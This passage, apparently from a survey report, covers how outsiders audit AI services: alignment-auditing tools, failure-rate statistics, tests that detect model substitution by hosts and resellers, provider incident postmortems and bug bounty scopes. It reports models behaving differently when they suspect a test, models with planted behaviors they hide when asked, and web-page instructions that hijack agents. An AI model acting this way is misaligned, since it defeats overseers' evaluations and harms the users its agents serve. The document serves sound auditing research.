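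Realism is a bigger concern, because models that suspect a test may behave differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Petri 2.0 added a classifier that checks the auditor's messages before the target receives them and requests a rewrite if they look implausible. Anthropic also rewrote many of the seeds. On Claude models, the two measures together cut the rate at which the target remarked that it was being tested by a median of 47.3%. But the rewritten scenarios hid the opportunities for misbehavior among mundane material, and some models overlooked them. This was part of the reason that scores for unrequested actions fell for several models.

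Version 3.0 followed in May 2026, when Anthropic gave the project to Meridian Labs to make it independent of any AI company. This was sensible, because Anthropic had been scoring its own models against its competitors'. The new version separates the auditor from the target, so users can replace or modify either one. An add-on called Dish runs the target with a product's real system prompt and surrounding software. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* lists three built-in products, the coding assistants Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Dish may be the most useful change for outsiders, because a test of the bare model can miss faults that arise elsewhere in the service, like those behind the Claude Code complaints.

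Petri tests many behaviors, each in little depth. Bloom, a companion tool incorporated into Petri 3.0, generates many scenarios to test a single behavior. Anthropic used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviors, including a form of flattery in which the model goes along with a user's delusions. Bloom measures each behavior by its elicitation rate, the share of conversations in which the judge scores the behavior's presence at 7 or more out of 10. Designing and generating all four tests took only a few days.

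Transluce, a nonprofit in San Francisco, trains its agents specifically to search for failures. Its profile on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes investigators trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. They write realistic prompts that bring out a specified behavior in open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen. Transluce also devised the propensity bound, a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a criterion stated in ordinary language. This is useful for behavior so rare that a tester might wait a long time to see it. But because the investigator chooses the prompts, the limit does not apply to the prompts users send.

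In August 2026 Transluce published a much larger study of more than 50,000 simulated conversations between chatbots and users in a mental health crisis. It covered 77 model versions, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* (2026). Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce measured 14 behaviors and found leading models far less likely than their predecessors to encourage suicide explicitly or to reinforce delusions. Most still helped too readily with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent. This failure is also systematic, but it is fairly subtle because the same request would be harmless from a novelist.

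Nobody has a complete list of a commercial model's flaws, so it is hard to say how many these agents miss. Researchers instead plant flaws in models and check whether an agent finds them. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an investigator agent solved one such exercise in only 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents run in parallel raised this to 42%. A second agent had the easier task of building a test for a behavior it was told to look for, and in 88% of runs its test correctly separated models with the planted behavior from models without it. *AuditBench* (2026) has since provided a set of 56 models with hidden behaviors that they do not disclose when asked, so researchers can compare auditing tools on the same models.

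Stronger models may do better now. But the investigator that succeeded 13% of the time could inspect the model's internals, and an outsider testing a commercial service usually can't do that. If an agent with less access looks for unknown flaws and finds none, that is weak evidence that there are none.

### Searching is different from counting

Suppose an agent writes 5,000 prompts designed to provoke a certain failure, and 50 of them succeed. The tester has 50 examples and perhaps a good description of the pattern, but can't conclude that the service fails 1% of the time.

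Let w be the share of users' queries that belong to the targeted kind, r₁ the failure rate on those queries, and r₀ the failure rate on all others. The rate that users experience is

r = w r₁ + (1 − w) r₀.

At best, the search estimates r₁, the failure rate on the targeted kind of query, and only if the agent's prompts resemble what users ask when they ask that kind of question. If they do, r₁ is 1%. Assuming the service makes no other errors, 100 million queries will produce 100,000 failures if a tenth of them are of the targeted kind, but only 100 if one in 10,000 is. The failure rate on other queries, r₀, is unlikely to be zero, but the agent didn't test those queries.

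The share of prompts that produce errors also depends on how good the search is. MultiMon's pairs produced errors 80% of the time and the control pairs 20%, although both went to the same four image systems. A better search would have raised the figure further without any change in the services. Anthropic similarly notes that the absolute values of Petri's scores depend on how many seeds could plausibly bring out the behavior, which is "largely arbitrary", so the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. But comparisons also depend on the mix of seeds. If one model flatters users and another misreports its own actions, adding seeds about flattery will make the first look worse.

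To estimate the failure rate p, a tester needs a random sample of users' queries. Suppose the tester tries 1,000 of them and finds no failures. The probability of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p ≈ 0.3%. The result is therefore compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of about 0.3%, or 300,000 errors in 100 million queries. For large samples without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of queries.

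| Random prompts, no failures found | Highest failure rate still compatible (95%) | Errors in 100 million queries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |

These limits assume that the test oracle detects every failure. If it detects only half, each limit doubles, so 1,000 prompts with no detected failures could still mean up to about 600,000 errors.

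Running a million prompts and judging the answers is expensive, and a popular service may handle more queries than that in an hour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures at that scale from a small test. They ask a model the same question many times to estimate its elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the unwanted behavior. They then use the largest of these probabilities to forecast what will happen over orders of magnitude more queries. The test queries still need to resemble the real ones.

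Outsiders have serious difficulty measuring how often a service fails, because the provider holds the logs. Xu and colleagues submitted trending queries to Google, and their language model judged that 2.7% of the claims in the resulting overviews contradicted a cited source. This is a proper estimate of a rate, but it covers only popular topics in the United States over 40 days, and the rate may be quite different for questions about a rare illness. Measuring failures in conversations is even harder, because few independent testers could get the data. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Simulations* that safety tests of mental health chatbots mostly use small simulated sets whose relationship to the language of real users is unknown. They analyzed 20,000 real conversations instead. Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, a mental health chatbot company.

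A provider can use both simulated deployment and adversarial auditing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats them as separate methods, alongside fixed tests for known risks, and discusses the limits of each.

### Testing by betting

Few testers on a budget fix the number of tests in advance. They try something, look at the answer, test further where it was wrong, and stop when they have seen enough. Ordinary significance tests are not valid when used this way. A tester who recalculates a p-value after every answer and stops as soon as it looks significant will eventually appear to find a fault in a service that has none.

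Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, show how a tester can work in this flexible way and still control the risk of a false accusation. They start by assuming that the service answers correctly at least a proportion q of the time in every group of inputs that makes up at least a share ε of the population (5% in their experiments). A failure mode is a group of at least that size in which the service's accuracy is below q.

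The tester bets against the claim, starting with one unit of imaginary money. Before each test, the tester picks a group that looks weak and draws an input from it at random. Once someone has marked the answer as right or wrong, the tester's money is multiplied by

p(Y; q − δ) / p(Y; q).

Here Y is the mark, and p(Y; γ) is the probability of that mark if the service is right with probability γ. The tester chooses δ, the amount by which the group's accuracy is assumed to fall below q.

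If q = 0.9 and δ = 0.3, a wrong answer multiplies the tester's money by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. The bet is fair if the service is right exactly 90% of the time, because the average multiplier is then 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1. Against a more accurate service, the tester loses money on average. According to a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 1/α units in a fair or losing game like this is at most α. The tester can therefore announce a failure mode whenever the money reaches 20 units, with at most a 5% risk of a false accusation. Four wrong answers in the first ten would be enough, since 4⁴ × (2/3)⁶ is about 22.5.

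Between bets, the tester may switch to another group, stop, or continue longer than planned, but must choose each group before seeing the answer and must count the lost bets.

Two refinements make the method more sensitive. One adjusts the assumed accuracy as answers come in. The other spreads the stake over different starting points, because an auditor may need a while to find the weak group. In simulations based on a set of science questions, the version with both refinements detected failure modes most often. An auditor given the weak group in advance could finish with 15 to 25 answers. Zhou and colleagues also tested a real system that extracts 28 kinds of social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but this ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. Their auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories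 even though it received only embeddings of the queries.

Passing such an audit is weaker evidence than failing it. Zhou and colleagues provide a second bet, against the claim that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode, and a service passes if this bet succeeds. In the simulations, auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a failure mode. A pass shows that a service has no failure modes only if the strategy is certain to eventually find any that exist.

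The method has limits that matter when reporting to a provider. It does not estimate average accuracy, because the tester deliberately looks for weak spots. It also needs a population of inputs to sample from. If a language model writes the inputs, the conclusion applies only to the kind of inputs that model writes. The 5% minimum also rules out narrow patterns. Questions about liver tests surely make up far less than 5% of Google searches, so a tester would have to define the population more narrowly, for example as questions about blood tests.

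The guarantee also does not cover grading mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of right answers, a service that is right 90% of the time will seem to be right 85.5% of the time. The average multiplier in the example then rises from 1 to 1.15, so the bet favors the tester and the 5% limit on false accusations no longer holds.

### How much can a black-box audit establish?

Better statistics cannot make up for everything an outsider cannot see. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors should have white-box access, which lets them study a model's weights and internal activity and retrain it for experiments. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to materials such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

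Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testers can miss unusual failures because a system accepts so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter. With access to the internals, a program can calculate which changes to an input would push the model toward a failure, instead of trying them one by one. They also argue that black-box testing makes it harder to find a failure's cause. An outsider cannot test the model separately from the filters around it or, as with the Artemis error, from the search results. They also warn that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those without fixing the underlying problem.

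Companies have resisted deeper access. Casper and colleagues quote Google, which told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. The researchers call this claim unsubstantiated. To prevent leaks, they suggest that auditors could run experiments through an interface that stops them from copying the model, or work in a secure room under a legal agreement.

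Casper and colleagues have the stronger case on rare failures and on finding causes, but their case is weaker for everyday errors. Someone who wants to know whether AI Overviews contradict their sources has to look at the overviews, and the model's weights would not include the search results or the rules that decide when an overview appears. White-box access also doesn't guarantee success, as the investigator's 13% success rate shows.

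A black-box audit can prove that a failure exists, and one well-documented output may be enough to do so. It can also show that a pattern is real by predicting new failures, and compare two services on the same prompts. If the tester has a random sample and a reliable way to judge whether outputs are correct, it can estimate a failure rate for a stated population. It cannot prove that a failure never occurs, and it can seldom identify the cause. Casper and colleagues ask auditors to disclose what access they had and what methods they used, and a report to a provider should do the same. For example, Google could check a finding that a language model marked 2,609 of 98,020 claims as contradicted by a cited page, in overviews for trending queries sent from Virginia. Google would have good reason to dispute the claim that "AI Overviews are wrong 2.7% of the time", because it goes beyond that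 evidence.

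## How can outsiders tell that a service has changed or is not the one advertised?

An audit describes a service as it was during the test. The provider may change the service a week later but keep the same name, and another company that claims to sell the same model may be running a different one. To detect either difference, a tester has to compare the service's answers with its earlier answers or with those of a trusted copy.

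Researchers began collecting such comparisons before ChatGPT existed. HAPI, a dataset that Lingjiao Chen and colleagues published in 2022, contains over 1.7 million outputs from commercial services for tasks such as image tagging and speech recognition, gathered from 2020 to 2022. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, a 2023 paper by Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, tested chatbots. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. An earlier version of the study had reported a much steeper fall, but every number in that test was prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that a model that merely switches from mostly answering "yes" to mostly answering "no" will seem to get much worse on such a test. A fall in accuracy can therefore show that a service has changed without showing that it has become less capable.

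### Why one name can cover different services

The simplest reason for a change is that the developer has updated the model. A host, meaning a company that runs someone else's model and sells access to it, may compress the model. Quantization, the usual method, stores each weight with fewer bits (often 8 or 4), which saves memory and money but slightly shifts the probability of each possible next word. A service may also route requests to different servers, or even different models, depending on the load. The software that serves the model can also have bugs.

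Honest hosts' outputs differ too, because their chips and software do the arithmetic slightly differently. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) set several hosts and a local copy of the same model to always pick the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). Over 100 queries, the hosts' outputs never matched the local ones exactly. A tester therefore can't treat a difference in wording as evidence of a different model, and has to check whether the answers differ more than chance would explain.

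### Comparing two samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from the service and several from a trusted copy. They then measure how far apart the two samples are with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average k(p, p′) + average k(q, q′) − 2 × average k(p, q).

Here p and p′ are two different answers from the trusted copy, q and q′ are two from the service, and k counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If the service runs the same model, its answers should resemble each other as much as they resemble the copy's answers, and the statistic will be close to zero.

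To decide whether a value is too large to be due to chance, the tester pools all the answers, then repeatedly shuffles them into two new groups and recalculates the statistic. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the original.

Suppose the prompt asks for a color and each sample has four one-word answers. The copy answers "red" three times and "blue" once, and the service answers "red" once and "blue" three times. Half of the pairs within each sample match, as do 6 of the 16 pairs across the samples, so the statistic is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight answers into two groups of four, 34 give a value of 0.25 or more, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance. If the copy had answered "red" four times and the service "blue" four times, the statistic would be 2. Only 2 of the 70 divisions reach that value,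 for a p-value of about 3%.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each side. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. It detected most swaps between different models every time, and swaps between closely related Llama models about three quarters of the time.

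Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (points of access to a model) at nine companies hosting Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11, including all four of Perplexity's, because their outputs differed from those of Meta's published weights. For Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B, the difference was about as large as it was for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each audit cost less than a dollar. At the time of writing, only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect the outputs. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, and the paper discloses that Liang is one of that company's founders.

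A flagged endpoint differs from the reference but may be just as good. On a set of programming tasks, differences in MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps.

The same test can detect drift in a closed model, whose weights outsiders do not have, if the tester saved answers from the service before the suspected change and uses them as the reference sample.

### Ranking a service's answers against a trusted copy

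The MMD test sends each prompt several times, which a host could learn to recognize. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each prompt only once. It ranks the service's answer among a trusted copy's answers to the same prompt. If the service runs the same model as the trusted copy, every rank should be equally likely.

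For each prompt, the tester gets one answer from the service and m answers from the copy, and uses the copy to score them all. At every position in an answer, the copy ranks all possible tokens by probability. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that the answer actually contains. An answer made up entirely of the copy's first choices scores 0, and more surprising wording scores higher. The service's answer then gets a relative rank,

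r = (L + U × T) / m,

where L is the number of the copy's answers with a lower score, T is the number with the same score, and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If five answers from the copy score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and the service's answer scores 0.5, then r = 4/5 = 0.8.

If the service runs the same model, its answer is simply one more draw from the same distribution, and r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Over n prompts, the values should therefore spread out evenly. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from this:

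ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²,

where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value. Take four prompts. Ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give ω² ≈ 0.02, while ranks of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 give about 0.78. With four prompts, chance alone produces a value above roughly 0.44 one time in twenty, so the second service fails. It keeps choosing words that the copy considers unlikely.

Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts, which required 100 paid queries and 10,000 answers from the local copy. They compared this test with an MMD test that also used 100 queries, sending each of ten prompts ten times. To imitate a host that alters only some of its traffic, they varied the share of queries going to the altered model from none to all and averaged the power over that range.

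| Altered model | Average power, rank-based test | Average power, MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

These averages do not give the detection rate for any particular host. A value of 0.05 is practically useless, since the test raises false alarms 5% of the time. The rank-based test did much better, at 0.86 or more, when the host had secretly added instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules.

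Zhu and colleagues also tried both tests on live hosts. The rank-based test flagged Llama at Nebius and Novita in 96% and 99% of repeated trials. For Mistral on Hugging Face, MMD raised an alarm in every trial, but the rank-based test did so in only 19%. The host was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. Once the researchers restored the space, the MMD alarms fell to 21%, so reporting the first result as a model swap would have been a mistake.

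### How a dishonest host can escape detection

The evidence on 8-bit compression conflicts. Gao and colleagues found that their test detected it well, but Cai and colleagues used the same method on smaller models and detected it less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from the compressed version. The test worked better on larger models until the host mixed in genuine answers. When only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version, the test detected it no more often than it raised false alarms. It seems safest to assume that passing either test is only weak evidence that a service isn't using mild compression.

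A host can also recognize likely test questions and answer those with the genuine model, or disclose less about how it produced its answers. The main attraction of the rank-based test is that its prompts look ordinary, which makes them harder to recognize, but Zhu and colleagues have not tried it against a host that knows exactly how it works.

Cruder checks fail more easily. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its compressed version, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. Asking the model its name doesn't work either, because the host can instruct it to give a different one.

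Stronger checks need the host's cooperation. If the host reveals the probabilities behind its answers, a tester can compare them with those of a trusted copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) describes a check in which both sides use the same random seed, so the tester can compare individual outputs instead of whole distributions. Cai and colleagues see most promise in processors with a sealed area that can certify which model is running. In their trial with 64 simultaneous requests, this method reduced throughput by less than 3%. Customers would have to trust the processor's manufacturer instead of the host, and hosts would have to agree to install the processors.

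### Gateways

Outsiders have no trusted copy of GPT-5 or Claude, but they can use the developer's own API as the reference when they test an intermediary. A gateway is an intermediary that sells access to many developers' models through one account. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called GateScope and uses it to test ten commercial gateways. The paper masks the gateways' names, for example as "b\*ie", so customers can't use the results to choose one.

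GateScope checks a model's identity by sending it 55 questions on mathematics, science, recent events and geography, five times each. A classifier is trained on answers from official APIs to identify whether each answer came from the advertised model. It recognized 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5. Of the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, five scored between 89% and 97%, and the others scored 71%, 48%, 35% and 13%. The gateway at 35% scored 86% on GPT-4o and 90% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that it handles GPT-5 requests differently rather than distorting all answers in the same way.

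GateScope tests for truncation, in which a gateway silently drops part of a conversation, by holding a 25-turn chat. It gives the model an identity and a preference, changes the preference midway, and asks about both at the end. The official GPT-4o passed all three memory checks in all five runs. Through one gateway, a\*yi, the model passed the first check in three of five runs, the second in one and the third in two. The gateway may have been cutting the history or using a weaker model, but Lin and colleagues can't tell which. The official GPT-4o-mini also usually failed the last two checks, so a failed check is evidence against a gateway only if the official version of the advertised model passes it.

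Lin and colleagues checked billing by multiplying each gateway's published prices by the token counts it reported. For GPT-4o, eight gateways charged exactly this amount, one charged 7.6% more and one charged 62.8% more. The check does not verify the token counts themselves, so one gateway passed despite reporting 82% more output tokens than the official API for the same test.

Response times varied most at b\*ie, the gateway with the 13% score for GPT-5, but they were also erratic at o\*er, where 97% of the GPT-5 answers looked genuine. Lin and colleagues measured from one location and treat response time only as supporting evidence.

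### Unofficial resellers

Some companies sell frontier models without authorization, often to customers in countries where the developers don't offer them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services shadow APIs. The researchers found that 187 research papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed, had used a total of 17 shadow APIs. They then tested eight models from each of three popular resellers, 24 endpoints in all.

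A fingerprinting tool, which compares a model's answers to set questions with those of known models, matched 11 of the 24 endpoints to a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the right model, but poorly. In a controlled trial on endpoints with known models, the tool wrongly flagged endpoints that served the advertised model 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. At that rate, fewer than one of the 11 mismatches should be a false alarm, though the trial covered only three endpoints that served the advertised model and three substitutions.

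Some of the mismatches do not look like fraud. Four of the 11 were to a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini, which would be unlikely to save money. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 in competition mathematics. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this gap is much smaller than one would expect. The tool can only name models in its reference list, so the real substitute may be a stronger model not on the list.

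Correct identification doesn't guarantee good answers either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test, yet they scored about 37% on medical exam questions, against 84% for Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to cut costs. A tester should compare performance as well as identity. The researchers found no relationship between price and lost accuracy.

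### Complaints that providers later confirmed

Users often complain that a model has become worse. The software developer Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, notes that such complaints are often unfounded. He was reporting an exception, in which a faulty software update at Anthropic degraded Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours in August 2025.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that on August 5, 2025 the company began mistakenly sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third, in a compiler,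 could exclude the most probable next token.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic credits users' specific examples with helping to isolate the faults. Users' complaints about Opus 3 led the company to undo the compiler-related change for that model too, and it added Opus 3 to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on September 12.

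An outside statistical test would probably have missed the first weeks of Anthropic's routing error. When 0.8% of requests are affected, 100 test prompts will on average include fewer than one affected request. The routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached the wrong server tended to stay there. Some users had bad service for hours while others, possibly including the tester, noticed nothing.

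The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 followed a similar course. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks" and that some users felt gaslit by the company's response. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company had meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but a caching bug kept deleting it at every turn after that. Claude gradually lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. Two unrelated internal experiments hid the bug from staff, who took over a week to find the cause. Anthropic thanks the users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples for making the repairs possible.

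The third change, the instruction to be less wordy, would have been hard to detect with daily benchmark runs. When Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop. On a test that the model passes about half the time, a tester who runs 50 tasks a day has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. If the 3% drop means three percentage points, the tester would need about 4,400 tasks before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting it, though somewhat fewer if the tasks were the same both times.

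Outsiders were better at noticing a problem than at explaining it. An Anthropic employee who posts as bcherny read five transcripts from a user and checked them against the company's records. Every request had been set to high effort, so the lowered reasoning default was not the cause. But Claude had not reasoned at all in the turns where it made things up. Replying to another user's detailed analysis, bcherny wrote that one of the changes under discussion only hid the reasoning and did not reduce it. Users could not have established either point from the outputs, but the first user contributed dated, identifiable conversations that the company could look up.

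### Who should be notified?

A fault may lie with the developer, the host or the reseller, and a tester can narrow this down by sending the same prompts through several channels at about the same time. If the answers are bad everywhere, the developer is the obvious company to notify. If they are bad at only one host, the tester should notify that host first, because Meta, for example, can't restore the missing space in Hugging Face's answers or change how Perplexity runs Llama.

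The fault sometimes lies with the developer rather than the intermediary. In 2025 misrouting affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock platform and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, and the stray Thai and Chinese characters appeared only on Anthropic's own service. A tester who compared the channels that August would have found the developer's version worse than the hosts'. The Claude Code faults of 2026 did not affect the raw API. Anthropic makes both, but if a fault appeared in Cursor and not in the API, the tester would need to contact Cursor's maker.

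Users who find a problem with an unofficial reseller may have nobody suitable to report it to. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time of writing. The researchers reported their findings to the official providers and to authors who had used the resellers. They did not contact the resellers during the study, because a warning could have changed the behavior they were measuring. OpenAI can't repair a reseller's version of GPT-5, but it warns that it may suspend accounts that resell its API in unsupported countries.

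A tester who finds a flaw through a reseller should reproduce it on the official API before reporting it to the developer, since the developer's model may not have produced the answer. Testing only through resellers can also make a flaw look smaller than it is. Under one attack that tries to get around a model's safety rules, Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90, while the resellers' versions scored about 0.67.

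## Where can errors be reported, and which ones do providers accept?

Once testers know which company is responsible for an error, they still need a way to report it. Many companies publish a disclosure policy that sets out what outsiders may report and how. These policies grew out of software security, so they usually cover leaks of user data but seldom cover factual errors, such as a false claim about Artemis II.

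### The policies of 264 vendors

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the companies from product lists in nine AI-related categories by Gartner, a market research firm, and excluded firms that merely put a chatbot on their website. They looked for policies on bug bounty platforms, through search engines and on each company's own site. They also checked for a security.txt file, in which a website lists its security contacts. Anthropic's file, for example, links to a reporting form.

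Of the 264 vendors, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 8% gave only a contact address. The researchers found no channel at the other 96 (36%), not even an email address for security problems. Some of these 96 may have a channel that the researchers missed, but a member of the public would probably miss it too.

Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Companies that make models did better than the rest, with 48% mentioning AI flaws and 8% lacking a reporting channel. Among vendors of data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel. A tester who finds a flaw in an app built on another company's model may struggle to report it, because the app's maker may have no channel for receiving reports and the tester may not know whose model it is. Piao and colleagues recommend that app makers either forward such reports or name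 the AI services they depend on.

The study sorts the vendors into three profiles. "Proactive" vendors (46, or 17%) explain how to report AI flaws. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encourage such reports, 29 add AI products or flaws to their existing lists, and eight direct AI problems to a separate channel that pays nothing. "Silent" vendors (115, or 44%) have a channel but don't mention AI. "Restrictive" vendors (103, or 39%) either have no channel (96) or refuse reports about AI (seven). The counts are slightly inconsistent, since 46 proactive vendors and seven refusals make 53 policies that mention AI, not 48.

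A vendor may accept a report of an AI flaw even if its policy doesn't mention AI. Cursor's policy did not, yet the company patched a flaw that let attackers run code through its assistant using prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the model will read.

The researchers also counted how often policies placed each kind of flaw in or out of scope. They found 140 such mentions, including these:

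| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its outputs) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (corrupting the training data) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to mislead a model) | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
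| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (a false statement presented as fact) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper's introduction puts the acceptance rate for hallucination reports at 17%, or one in six, but the paper's counts give one in seven. Both figures are shares of the few mentions of hallucination, not of the 264 vendors or the 48 that discuss AI. At most one vendor in the whole sample explicitly accepted reports of hallucinations, and most said nothing about them.

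These figures describe policies up to August 2025, and policies have been changing quickly. Piao and colleagues traced 205 AI-related changes since 2018, most of them in 2023 and 2024. They classed OpenAI as having only a separate, unpaid channel for AI problems, which is no longer accurate.

### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accept now

OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty on March 25, 2026 for problems that pose a real risk of abuse or harm but don't count as security vulnerabilities. It covers harmful actions by agents (AI systems that act for a user), leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around OpenAI's account restrictions. Quinn, a journalist at the technology site Digit, reports a top reward of $7,500.

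The program sets a numerical standard for one kind of flaw. If an attacker's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or take a harmful action, the behavior must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. The announcement doesn't give a minimum number of attempts. Six successes in ten attempts would be weak evidence that an attack meets the standard, because an attack that works only 40% of the time would do at least that well in about one of every six sets of ten attempts. Fifteen successes in 20 would be much stronger evidence, since the same attack would do at least that well in fewer than one of every 500 sets of 20.

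The 50% rule spares OpenAI's staff from investigating results they can't repeat, but it excludes some serious attacks. For example, an attacker might plant instructions on a web page that hijack one in ten of the agents that read it. If 10,000 agents read the page, the attack succeeds 1,000 times.

Other flaws may qualify case by case if the researcher identifies a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The Artemis error would meet neither condition. A pattern like the misleading liver-test summaries might be more likely to qualify if the reporter could propose a specific repair, such as withholding a summary when the patient's age and sex are unknown. But outsiders often can't tell what the repair should be. The caching bug in Claude Code had a discrete remedy, but users who saw only the assistant's forgetfulness couldn't find it.

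OpenAI's older bounty covers conventional security and pays far more. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes changes the company announced in November. Critical vulnerabilities in core products such as ChatGPT can earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and exceptional ones up to $100,000 before bonuses. High-quality reports now earn a multiple of the base reward. Ordinary users can use OpenAI's "Report Content" form, which Longpre and colleagues describe as a channel for content that breaks the company's policies or falls short of expectations.

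Google started its AI bounty program in October 2025 and moved AI issues into it from an older program for abuse. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, the highest base reward is $20,000, and bonuses can raise it to $30,000. The program excludes problems with the content of answers, jailbreaks and "alignment issues". According to SecurityWeek, reports sent through the feedback buttons should include the model used, the context and other metadata. Someone who clicks thumbs-down under an AI Overview can describe the context but probably doesn't know which version of the model produced the overview.

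Anthropic runs two bounties. The general one covers the company's infrastructure and code. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) closed its older, separate disclosure program and redirected reporters to this one. Anthropic lists jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations as out of scope, but invites people to email it about safety issues "with enough detail for us to replicate the issue". The second, narrower bounty, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of prompts. The jailbreak must extract detailed answers to a set of harmful questions about biology. Participants must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement.

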